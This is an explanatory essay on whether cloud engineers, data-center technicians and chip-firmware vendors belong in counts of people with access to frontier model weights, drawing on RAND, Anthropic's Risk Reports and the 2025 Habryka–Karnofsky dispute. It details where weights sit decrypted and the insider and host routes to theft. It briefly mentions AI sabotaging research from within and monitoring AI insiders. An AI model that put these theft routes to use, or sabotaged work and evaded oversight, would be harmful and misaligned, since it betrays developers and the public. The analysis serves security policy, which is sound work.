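# Should cloud, data-center and hardware-vendor staff count among the people with access to frontier model weights?

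## What a weight-access count measures and whose staff handle the machines

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, billions or more in a large language model, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights, suitable chips and the model's architecture (the plan for combining the numbers) can run the model. Most developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) keep the weights secret and sell only the models' outputs. They also describe, in varying detail, how tightly they limit access to the weights. A weight-access count is the number of people a developer says, or could say, have access to a model's weights.

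AI developers mostly keep model weights on machines that other companies build, house and repair. Those companies' cloud engineers, data-center technicians and chip firmware developers all work on the machines. Whether these outside staff belong in the count depends on what the count is for.

A weight-access count is mainly meant to gauge the risk of theft. The research organization RAND (2024) singled out the weights because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into producing them. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring, which covers only the developer's own service, and can remove the model's trained-in refusals with some further training.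 Nobody can recall a leaked copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

Headcount matters because each person with access adds to the chance of a leak. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) includes a simple calculation by Nevo, who directs the RAND center behind the study. If each of *n* people would keep the weights safe with probability *p*, and they act independently, the chance of no leak is *p* to the power *n*. For fifty employees whom a chief executive trusts at 98%, that is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance of a leak is nearly two in three. Nevo called the estimate simplistic, and it assumes that any of the fifty could steal the whole file. A thousand people at 99.9% each give nearly the same result, 0.37. A large enough group of outside staff can therefore matter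 even when each member is very unlikely to attempt a theft, or very unlikely to succeed.

A developer can use the count to decide whose permissions to cut, an auditor can compare it with the list of existing accounts, and a regulator can compare it across companies or years. All of them need to know what counts as access. Nevo pointed out that every chatbot user has access to the weights in some sense, through a narrow interface that returns only text. In August 2024, Nevo said "hundreds" of people had fuller access even at the most security-minded labs. Nevo listed model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers, who study a model's inner workings. These all seem to be the developer's own employees, as do the fifty in the calculation. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply over the right number. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless authorization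 shrank to something like the low tens of people, while others found such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND also set out five security levels, which later discussions of weight security often use. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals, SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, and RAND judged it unachievable in 2024. Insiders, people who misuse a trusted position, first appear at SL3, where RAND's example is "company employees". The scale treats cloud companies as a protection at SL1, where the physical security measure is keeping the weights in a cloud provider's data center.

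### The path of the weights

When a developer that rents its machines from one large cloud company finishes training a model, the developer's software writes the weights to the cloud company's storage service. The file is big. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a public assessment of the dangers of the company's Claude models, refers to "multi-terabyte" weights. The storage service typically cuts such a file into pieces and keeps spare copies on disks in different racks or buildings. The cloud company's engineers run the service, and its own or a contractor's technicians replace failed disks. If the cloud company leases the building, a separate data-center operator employs the guards and electricians.

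To serve customers, the developer then copies the weights to the machines that run the model. The weights travel through switches and cables that the cloud company's network engineers maintain, and between cities they may travel over a telecommunications carrier's fiber.

At the far end, a server loads the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. These may be graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or AMD, or chips that a cloud company designs for itself, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. One accelerator holds far less than several terabytes, so the software splits a large model across many accelerators. The cloud company's engineers maintain the server and, where it has one, the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines and keeps them apart. Firmware, the low-level software built into each chip or board, runs beneath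 the hypervisor. The chip's vendor usually writes and signs the firmware, so that the chip will accept only the vendor's version.

Eventually the hardware wears out. Accelerator memory loses its contents once the power is off, but a disk keeps its data for years. A technician pulls the old disk and wipes or shreds it, or hands it to a disposal contractor who does. A faulty accelerator board may go back to its manufacturer for repair.

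In this example, the developer employs none of the people who run the equipment along the route. It does have encryption, which protects the weights better at some points than at others. Encryption at rest means that the storage service scrambles the file before writing it to disk, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. Encryption in transit does the same for data crossing a network. Both are routine, but an ordinary server must decrypt the weights before it can run the model. A layer of a neural network essentially computes *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is a table of weights and *x* is the list of input numbers. Encryption turns *W* into digits that look random, and multiplying those digits by *x* gives noise. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that an attacker already on the machine can just wait until the weights are decrypted.

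Encryption in use is meant to close this gap. Homomorphic encryption allows some calculations directly on encrypted data, but in 2024 it was far too slow for large networks. Confidential computing is more practical. It keeps the decryption key inside a protected part of the hardware that runs only approved code. The weights are readable only there, which is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading them. Nevo found unusually strong agreement among experts in favor of it, but warned that the hardware was not yet ready for heavy use and would not stop every attack. RAND placed it at SL4, so a developer could meet the first three levels even if the weights were readable on a cloud company's server whenever the model ran.

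### Three groups of outside staff, four kinds of access

Site reliability engineers (SREs) and other host engineers keep the cloud company's servers, storage and networks running, mostly remotely, through administrative accounts. Data-center technicians install, cable, repair and remove the equipment. Chip and firmware vendor staff design the components, write and sign the code inside them, and sometimes examine returned parts. Vendor staff are the easiest to forget because they may never enter the building or log in to the server, but their code runs on every machine that holds the weights. Nevo said in 2024 that GPU firmware usually went unaudited.

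A developer's researcher, a cloud engineer and a hardware technician can each have a different kind of access to the same model's weights. The researcher, who has formal permission to work with the weights, has authorized access. The cloud company's site reliability engineer, who logs in to diagnose a fault on a server running the model, has logical access, which is a way into the system through accounts, networks or software. The engineer can have this even if the developer never granted them access to the weights. The technician who opens the server has physical access to its boards, disks and cables. Effective access is the practical ability to obtain a usable copy of the weights, with or without permission, and any of the three might have it or lack it. The researcher lacks it if the approved tools output only text. The engineer lacks it if the cloud company's software blocks engineers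 from reading a customer's memory, and the technician lacks it if they have only an encrypted disk and no key.

A count of authorized access would include only the researcher. A count of effective access could also include staff who handle the machines, depending on their jobs and the machines' design.

### Where frontier models run now

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists the "surfaces" through which people reach each model. For Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February 2026, these were Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Microsoft Azure, along with Anthropic's own direct service. Versions of Claude for national security work were on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance. (That rule is about users. Anthropic's list does not cover the people who maintain the servers.)

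A surface is where a customer uses the model, and it doesn't show whose servers hold the weights. For example, calling Anthropic's service "direct" does not mean that Anthropic owns the hardware. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that cloud providers own the data centers and GPUs on which the company's models run. The S-1 is the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 ahead of its stock-market listing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used it to list the company's suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the main clouds and SpaceX, which has deals to supply up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Anthropic has described Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner. Anthropic says that one Amazon cluster, Project Rainier, has hundreds of thousands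 of chips across several US data centers.

Smaller companies are also involved. Kahn mentions deals with Nscale and Lambda. Epoch AI, a research group, describes financing for five data centers that Anthropic is leasing from Fluidstack, alongside more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Each new host that receives the weights adds another copy and another workforce, and, as RAND warns, one poorly protected copy undoes the protection of all the others.

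Anthropic is also planning data centers under the name Anthropic Direct, but some of the staff will still work for outside companies. Forlini reports that outside partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, and that Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them.

OpenAI has also been expanding to more cloud companies. Microsoft's exclusive license to its technology ended in 2026, and by October OpenAI was bringing its models to Google Cloud, which put them on all three of the big US clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Microsoft remains its main cloud partner (최, 2026, *오픈AI, 구글클라우드에도 공급⋯AI 모델 '멀티클라우드' 경쟁*). A catalog listing alone doesn't show that a cloud company hosts the models, but OpenAI said in 2025 that it was running ChatGPT and its API on Google Cloud, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商*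 (2026). TensorWave, a much smaller cloud company, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). OpenAI has its own compute and data-center units, now under a former xAI executive (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*), but such units can plan and supervise sites without employing the people who maintain the servers.

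Meta runs its own large data centers and has publicly released the weights of many of its Llama models. A weight-access count is pointless for those models, since anyone may download them. For a model that Meta keeps closed, the count would start with Meta's infrastructure staff.

Google develops the Gemini models and also runs one of the three big clouds. A Google site reliability engineer who maintains TPU servers therefore works for the model's developer when the servers hold Gemini but for a third party when they hold Claude, even though the engineer's tools and privileges could be identical in both cases. If each company counted only its own employees, Google's total might include this engineer and Anthropic's might omit them, so the two totals would not be comparable.

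The same thing happens at SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX rented out the data center after it had trouble linking the site to its other facilities for Grok. The agreement also covers Colossus 2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). A SpaceX technician there is in-house staff for Grok and outside staff for Claude. Renting to other AI companies now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the tenants include Google, which has its own cloud.

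## What developers' published security statements count

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its model weights but doesn't say how many people have access to the weights. The wording indicates whose access Anthropic manages. Before anyone gets access, "a second employee" has to approve the request. Only approved, Anthropic-managed devices can log in to systems containing the weights.

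The device rule probably does not mean that only Anthropic employees can reach the weights. A cloud company's site reliability engineer normally works from a computer that the cloud company manages. If the rule covered every way into a server that holds Claude's weights, this engineer could not log in to repair one. The rule most likely covers logins through accounts that Anthropic controls, but not the cloud company's administrative accounts. The cloud companies may also have blocked their own engineers from these servers. That would be a much stronger protection, and Anthropic would have good reason to advertise it, but it is not among the ten controls.

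Six of the ten govern how people log in and what they can do from their devices. Besides the two above, Anthropic allows only pre-approved software on employees' devices, uses physical security keys, requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations. These measures should hinder a thief who has stolen an Anthropic employee's password, but they may never affect an outside engineer who works on the server itself, beneath the accounts that the cloud company gives its customers.

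Three more controls restrict where data can go, and these could also affect outside staff. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, separates networks from each other, and prevents software from writing the weights to storage outside its own perimeter. The speed limit helps because the files are so large. Anthropic does not give the limit, but if it were 10 megabytes per second, a two-terabyte file would take more than two days to copy out, and someone might notice in that time. The limit slows anyone whose copy has to cross the restricted network, but not a technician who carries out a disk (though encryption at rest should make the disk useless). The storage rule restricts Anthropic's own staff, but it also depends on outside staff because it uses policy features of the cloud platform, which the cloud company's engineers write and run.

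The remaining control is central monitoring, which gathers logs from across Anthropic's infrastructure and flags unusual patterns. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the logs include what a cloud company's engineers do on the host.

Anthropic was already discussing weight access in terms of employees in October 2024, when it published non-binding plans for stronger safeguards. The plans were still on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plans, several clearance levels would govern "employee access to sensitive assets", and access to the weights would need a justification and "employee approval". The item on buying hardware covered employees' own computers, and the item on cloud security covered mistakes in Anthropic's cloud settings, which the company planned to audit regularly.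 Neither item dealt with the people who run the servers.

The same plans show that even a count of employees needs a careful definition. Anthropic wanted to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access that carries as few permissions as possible. Temporary access normally produces several different counts. In an invented example, 200 employees are allowed to request access, 60 request it in a given quarter, and 5 have it right now. A developer could honestly publish any of these numbers as its weight-access count. None of them would include an outside engineer with standing privileges on the servers, because that engineer never files a request.

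### Insiders and the threat model

Anthropic's threat model, its account of which attackers it is trying to stop, covers several routes that outside staff could use. In February, the company sorted possible attacks on the weights into six categories, including physical attacks, supply chain attacks and compromise of cloud infrastructure. The protections apply to models at ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), Anthropic's tier for models that could give meaningful help with, for example, biological weapons. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were in this tier but the smaller Haiku 4.5 was not, so a count of the people with access to one Claude model's weights may be wrong for another.

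At ASL-3, Anthropic aims to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It excludes state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. Its stated reason is that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

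In a footnote to the report, Anthropic counts insiders as "sophisticated" if they have persistent access to a system that handles the weights or may request temporary access to one. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes a junior researcher who may file an access request but might not include an expert hacker in the sales department. The second-employee rule therefore applies mainly to people whom the threat model excludes. It still helps, because a thief who takes over one employee's account would need a second approval. Anthropic describes the rule's purpose similarly, as making it harder for a single compromise to lead to unauthorized access.

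Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic words the exclusion slightly differently. It excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to those systems, as if these were two groups, and doesn't mention people who can only request access. This difference could change a count substantially. In the invented example above, the footnote would include all 200 eligible employees, while a definition based on persistent access might include almost none.

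A cloud company's site reliability engineer can easily have persistent access to a system that processes Claude's weights. The threat model excludes the engineer if they count as an insider; otherwise they are a non-state outsider whom Anthropic's defenses are supposed to stop. The February report doesn't settle which is right, and a public dispute over this question followed when Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders in May 2025.

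A threat model can't replace a count. When a developer calls someone "out of scope", it is not claiming that its defenses would stop that person, who may still have access. A developer could report 300 sophisticated insiders without promising to stop them. In some ways the number would be most useful for this group, because where defenses aren't designed to stop a person, safety depends much more on that person's honesty, which is the *p* in Nevo's calculation. The size of the group is the *n*.

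### More providers, more redactions

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A security commentary published the next day, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), goes through the new appendix on weight security. The scope had not changed and still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3" while the models had become far more capable.

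The new material relevant to outside staff was a warning about suppliers. According to the commentary, Anthropic expects its attack surface (the set of places where someone could attack) to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. The warning doesn't name outside staff but implicitly covers them, because the maturity of a provider's security depends partly on how it vets its engineers, limits their privileges and records what they do.

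Nevo's formula shows how much the unevenness could matter. In a made-up example, 100 people at an established provider could each steal the weights, and each has a 99.99% chance of not doing so. The chance that none of them does is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99. The developer then adds a newer provider with 50 such people at 99.9% each, which gives 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95. The new provider has half as many people, but the chance of a leak there is nearly 5%, compared with 1% at the old one. Readers couldn't tell from a published total of 150 where most of the risk is, but separate counts for each provider would show it.

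Two other trends in the appendix make outside access more dangerous. According to the commentary, Anthropic thinks AI models are improving faster than defenses, so attackers will become harder to stop. Anthropic also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as it closes off other ways of misusing or copying its models, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly and making it harder to train a rival model on Claude's outputs. If so, a thief would have reason to offer a larger bribe to anyone who can reach the weights, whoever employs them.

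The August report also covers Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which show why a count of people with access should be based on the weights and not the product name. Mythos 5 was available by invitation only because of its hacking ability, while Fable 5 was on general release with more safety filters. According to the commentary, the two have identical weights, so every server running Fable 5 also held the weights of Mythos 5. Restricting which customers could use Mythos 5 therefore did not reduce the number of outside staff who maintained machines holding its weights.

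The public also got fewer details about the controls themselves. In February, Anthropic listed ten controls and marked a redaction on one, the second-employee rule. In August it again listed ten but, according to the commentary, redacted caveats on six without identifying which. The redacted caveats may or may not include exceptions for cloud companies' engineers.

### Contractors and competitors

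A passage in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers more than employees. That version took effect on July 8 and was still the newest one Anthropic (2026) listed on December 2. The passage applies once AI can automate AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly explains a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to thezvi, the company judged in the August report that its models could not yet fully replace its researchers.

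Anthropic recommends that, at that point, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require limits on "employees and contractors", including the chief executive, meant to stop them from getting around internal rules on what staff may do with the company's models. Anthropic's concerns include internal tools with fewer restrictions than its products, and unauthorized changes to a model.

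The contractors in this passage are therefore probably people who work at the developer and use its own tools, such as an engineer on a temporary contract. A technician whom a cloud company hires through an agency is the cloud company's contractor, though the phrase "other insiders" might cover that technician. The passage is compatible with counting outside staff, but it would be a stretch to cite it as a decision to do so.

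It is also a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's own plans for the same threshold include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by human and AI insiders. It is unclear whether a cloud company's repair work on a server would appear in those logs.

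The recommendation on outside attackers raises a different problem for hosts. Anthropic thinks security at this stage should be roughly at RAND's SL4 and should defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers under such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

Several of Anthropic's computing suppliers, including Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, are also competing developers. A shared regime might reasonably lower Anthropic's concern that Google's management would order someone to copy Claude, but it would do much less about a single Google engineer who takes a bribe from a foreign intelligence service. Smaller hosts such as Fluidstack and Nscale are not frontier developers, so a regime for developers might not cover them. A count that excluded every company in the regime could therefore include the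 small hosts' engineers but omit Google's, although both groups maintain machines that hold the same weights.

A developer that followed the SL4 recommendation would be partly protected against outside staff even if it had never counted them among the people with access, because SL4 includes confidential computing.

### Counting companies instead of people

In 2023, OpenAI described weight access by company, saying that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside OpenAI and Microsoft. Unlike a count of employees, this names the host, which is useful because a reader could see that the weights were on another company's machines and ask that company about its staff. But OpenAI did not say how many people at either company had access, and its statement would have been true whether ten Microsoft engineers could reach the weights or a thousand.

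The 2023 description is out of date because OpenAI now also uses Google Cloud, whose machines presumably hold the weights as well. TensorWave's may soon hold them too, depending on what OpenAI runs there. Even an updated description would probably name only cloud companies. A developer could truthfully leave out the operator of a leased building and the vendor that writes a chip's firmware, because neither receives the weights in the ordinary sense.

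When Google, Meta or xAI runs a model only in its own data centers, a list of companies would be even less informative, because it would name only the developer.

### Why outside staff drop out

Anthropic's list of controls omits outside staff without explanation. The company has explained two related decisions, to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threat model and to withhold some details about security and suppliers. The other likely explanations are inferences.

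The most ordinary explanation for leaving out cloud staff is that a developer would normally count from its own identity system, the database of who has which account and what each account may do. A security team can search it and get a list of names within minutes. The cloud company's engineers are in the cloud company's database, so to include them the developer would have to ask each host for a number, agree on what the number means, and trust the answer. Anthropic's published texts don't confirm that it counts this way, but the controls fit the explanation well, since many of them concern accounts and devices that Anthropic manages.

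Outside staff also seldom have authorized access. Under Anthropic's 2024 plans, a person gets access to the weights by giving a justification that an employee approves. A technician replacing a network card needs no such approval, because they aren't asking to see the weights. A count of approvals would therefore omit the technician, even if it were an accurate count of authorized access. This is another inference. The omission is harmless if the developer makes clear that it is counting authorized access, but it becomes a problem when readers take the figure for effective access.

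Anthropic says it excludes sophisticated insiders from its security commitments because its security isn't yet good enough to stop them. That reason would apply to outside staff only if Anthropic regarded them as insiders. Even then, it would explain why the company makes no promises about them, but not why nobody publishes how many there are.

A developer may also overlook a workforce. Anthropic did this with a different group of outside workers, hired by its vendors to rate and test its models' answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these workers' conversations with Claude. According to the commentary, the group included roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, and the gap covered about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of anything they would have flagged.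 Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. None of this involved access to the weights, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has overlooked cloud engineers. But Anthropic published its February 2026 *Risk Report* during that period, before it had noticed the gap.

Confidentiality is the reason Anthropic has stated most often, though always about redactions in general. In its current policy, Anthropic says it redacts Risk Reports to protect details about, among other things, "organizations with whom we work". Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gives two grounds for redacting text: the text would make misuse easier, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Both could apply to details of a supplier's staffing. A list of the jobs that come with access to a server would help someone looking for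 a person to bribe, and a contract might forbid the developer from disclosing it.

A rounded total would reveal much less than a detailed breakdown. Anthropic's prospectus already names its main suppliers, and a sentence such as "our count excludes cloud providers' staff" would tell an attacker almost nothing new. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold a detailed breakdown, but a weak reason not to say whether a count includes outside staff. Outside reviewers could check the details that stay confidential. For the 2025 report, Anthropic showed all the redacted text to METR, an independent evaluator, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. A developer could do the same with a confidential count if its hosts were willing to supply the numbers.

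## The 2025 dispute over whether cloud staff are Anthropic "insiders"

In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By November, critics and Anthropic staff were arguing in public about whether the footnote applied to people who work for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Much of the argument was about what "access" means, which is also the main difficulty in counting the people with access to model weights.

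Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) names seven groups of attackers that ASL-3 security should mostly stop, including organized cybercrime groups, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". Like the February 2026 *Risk Report*, it leaves out of scope about ten well-resourced non-state groups and any state programs that specifically target Anthropic.

The footnote to "internal employees" divides insiders into two groups, using the same test that Anthropic reused in 2026. An insider is sophisticated if they have persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access, and basic otherwise. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated ones and any insider compromised by a state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic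 called the change a "minor revision".

In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the excluded people added little risk. Its main worry about biological weapons was that many people would get a model without safeguards, and it thought a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to ignore its restrictions) was more likely to cause this than theft. Its worry about automated AI research was that the AI would sabotage the company's work from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

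Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected nine days after the change and one day after Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place. Anthropic had not explained what it meant by "systems that process model weights." Greenblatt guessed that an employee had access to such a system if they could work with the weights in any way other than through a tightly restricted interface. This could describe a large share of the technical staff, in which case the revision was not minor.

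Greenblatt also thought the exclusion might weaken protection against attackers who were still in scope. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop the employee may not stop the criminals. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-person authorization and limits on outgoing data, which partly address this concern. The concern also applies to a cloud company's engineers, because a criminal who hijacks an engineer's account is still in scope even if the policy excludes the engineer as an insider.

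The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had weakened its requirement because it could not meet the old one, though Greenblatt also listed several ways the company could have been in compliance all along. All of this was about Anthropic's own employees.

### Habryka's argument about the hosts

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, applied the question to cloud companies in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). He started from the premise that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Habryka saw no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

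Two exclusions might have covered cloud staff. The first was for "insiders," but Habryka thought the word clearly meant people who work at Anthropic. The second was for about ten non-state actors that can build new attacks out of undisclosed software flaws. A team that already controls the data center doesn't need such flaws. Habryka also argued that if Amazon and Google were on the list, so many other organizations would qualify that it could hardly be limited to ten.

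Customers could use Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Anthropic had just announced that it would be available on Microsoft's cloud too. From this, Habryka inferred that the weights were in many ordinary data centers, without the extra precautions of high-security government clouds. Regional availability is indirect evidence, because a cloud company can forward a request to machines in another region. But the two Anthropic employees who replied did not deny that the cloud partners had the weights.

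Habryka then asked what would happen if a senior executive at one of these companies wanted a copy of Claude. Anthropic probably had no cameras in the buildings and no entry logs that it could verify. The executive could have someone alter the logs, or redirect a new copy to a machine chosen for the purpose. The company's espionage team would have as much time with the hardware as it needed.

The last step in Habryka's argument was that a competent team with unlimited physical access could copy the weights from a running machine "without too much difficulty". Habryka cited an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, which means running a model so that the host can't read it. Most of the measures in that paper were not standard practice in data centers, so Habryka doubted that Anthropic's hosts had them all. This is a reasonable inference about the hosts' general practice, but it doesn't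 show that any particular attack would work, which has to be judged from the laboratory evidence.

In an earlier thread on the same issue, a commenter had challenged this step in Habryka's argument. The commenter wrote that customers often have to trust their cloud company to some degree and use other technical and organizational controls to reduce the risk, and that Habryka had not shown those controls were inadequate. The commenter added that some of the same cloud companies host Top Secret data for the US government, so they presumably know how to restrain their own staff. Habryka replied that Claude ran mostly in normal data centers, and that nobody in computer security Habryka had spoken to thought these were safe from the executives in charge of them.

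Habryka's main complaint was that Anthropic was probably breaking a written commitment. Habryka did not consider the hosting arrangements especially reckless, and was not sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world. In a postscript, Habryka guessed, with less confidence, that Microsoft's data centers were less secure than the other two companies', so outside attackers might get in as well.

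### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in a note on the post that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to every deployment without exception, including those in the cloud. He would not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even if its executives approved the attempt. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

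Clinton's two answers are compatible, because Anthropic can use the same protections everywhere without designing them to stop a host's executives. But a reader who saw only the first answer might think Anthropic was promising to stop those executives.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote more directly that Habryka's scenario was "out of scope for our RSP". He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. Habryka concluded from these replies that Anthropic regarded the cloud companies' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders. He objected that, on that reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive in return for a promise not to use them, and still comply with the RSP.

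Karnofsky argued that the category is a natural one because people with authorized access are hard to guard against wherever they work, and because a company already has selfish reasons to limit their number and vet them. Karnofsky was mainly worried about terrorists, acting alone or in small groups, and did not think a theft by a cloud company would add much to that risk.

Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to systems, not to weights. He said a data-center executive could more or less "just walk up to" the machines, whether or not Anthropic had authorized the executive to see the weights. Karnofsky then said that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorized access to the weights, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded differently.

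In a later comment, Karnofsky said that the groups in scope included employees of partner organizations "who have physical access to machines but not authorized access to weights". He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against these employees, but added that this was not his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

Karnofsky first placed the scenario out of scope, but by the end most of the people who could carry it out were in scope. The clarification leaves three possible readings of the footnote, which are the same for Anthropic's own researchers but differ for outside staff. In the table, "covered" means Anthropic's ASL-3 defenses should stop the person.

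| Person | Only Anthropic's staff are insiders (Habryka) | Anyone with access to the machines is an insider (Habryka's first understanding of the replies) | Sophisticated insiders have authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky's clarification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher who may request the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud technician who can touch the server but has no permission to see the weights | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
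| Cloud employee whom Anthropic has authorized to access the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |

Habryka's reading and Karnofsky's clarification both imply that the policy covers most outside staff. The remaining dispute was whether Anthropic's defenses would work. Habryka accepted that the clarification was important but thought the claim of strong protection was unlikely to be true. Karnofsky also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft as a security incident even if the attacker was out of scope.

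Karnofsky's comments also suggested that some people at the cloud companies might have authorized access to the weights, though he didn't say so outright or identify anyone. This surprised Habryka, who had assumed that nobody there was allowed to look at them. If such people exist, even a count limited to people with authorized access should include them.

### The estimates

Habryka thought about 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders if the term included everyone with access to the machines. Readers of the policy, including Habryka, had expected 50 to 100. Both figures are his personal estimates, and he didn't show how he arrived at them.

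The lower range may be too low even for Anthropic's own staff. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had fuller access to the weights even at the most security-minded labs, and Greenblatt's interpretation of "systems that process model weights" could include much of Anthropic's technical workforce. The higher range might be too low or too high. Checking it would require figures from every host on how many people can log in to the relevant servers and how many can enter the rooms that hold them.

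Karnofsky believed that most of the people with access would be inside Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access. His view is compatible with Habryka's estimate, because Karnofsky was counting people with authorized access, while Habryka was counting people who could gain access to the machines.

After the clarification, Habryka wrote that "hundreds" of people still had both the opportunity and the motive to get Claude's weights, then added in a footnote that it might be only tens. This doesn't correct the earlier estimate of 2,000 to 3,000, because most technicians have no particular motive to steal a model and so would be counted only in that estimate.

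None of these headcounts helps much in estimating the risk of the theft Habryka described. Nevo's formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to steal. If an executive orders a theft, one decision can involve a whole team, and the risk depends more on how many companies host the weights than on how many technicians they employ. A count of outside staff is more useful for judging the risk from individuals who act alone, for example after taking a bribe.

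Habryka gave a 50% chance that at least one of the three host companies had an espionage team capable of stealing the weights. He gave about a 6% chance that any of them would, within the next year, consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk. That year ended in November 2026, but the forecast is hard to score because a successful theft might never become public.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought the chance of Microsoft stealing Claude was close to zero. He argued on Twitter that Microsoft would lose far more from being caught than it could gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises the chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of being caught is below 10%. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3% of the company's value. At a 10% chance of being caught, the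 expected loss would exceed that gain only if exposure cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value.

Hodak answered that this was the wrong way to think about a felony that could send executives to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests even though, in his view, they had less to gain. The example shows that large companies sometimes commit serious fraud, but it doesn't support a figure as specific as 6%. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely, but argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand espionage teams in general, not just those with a strong motive to attack it.

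### Testing the readings against the text

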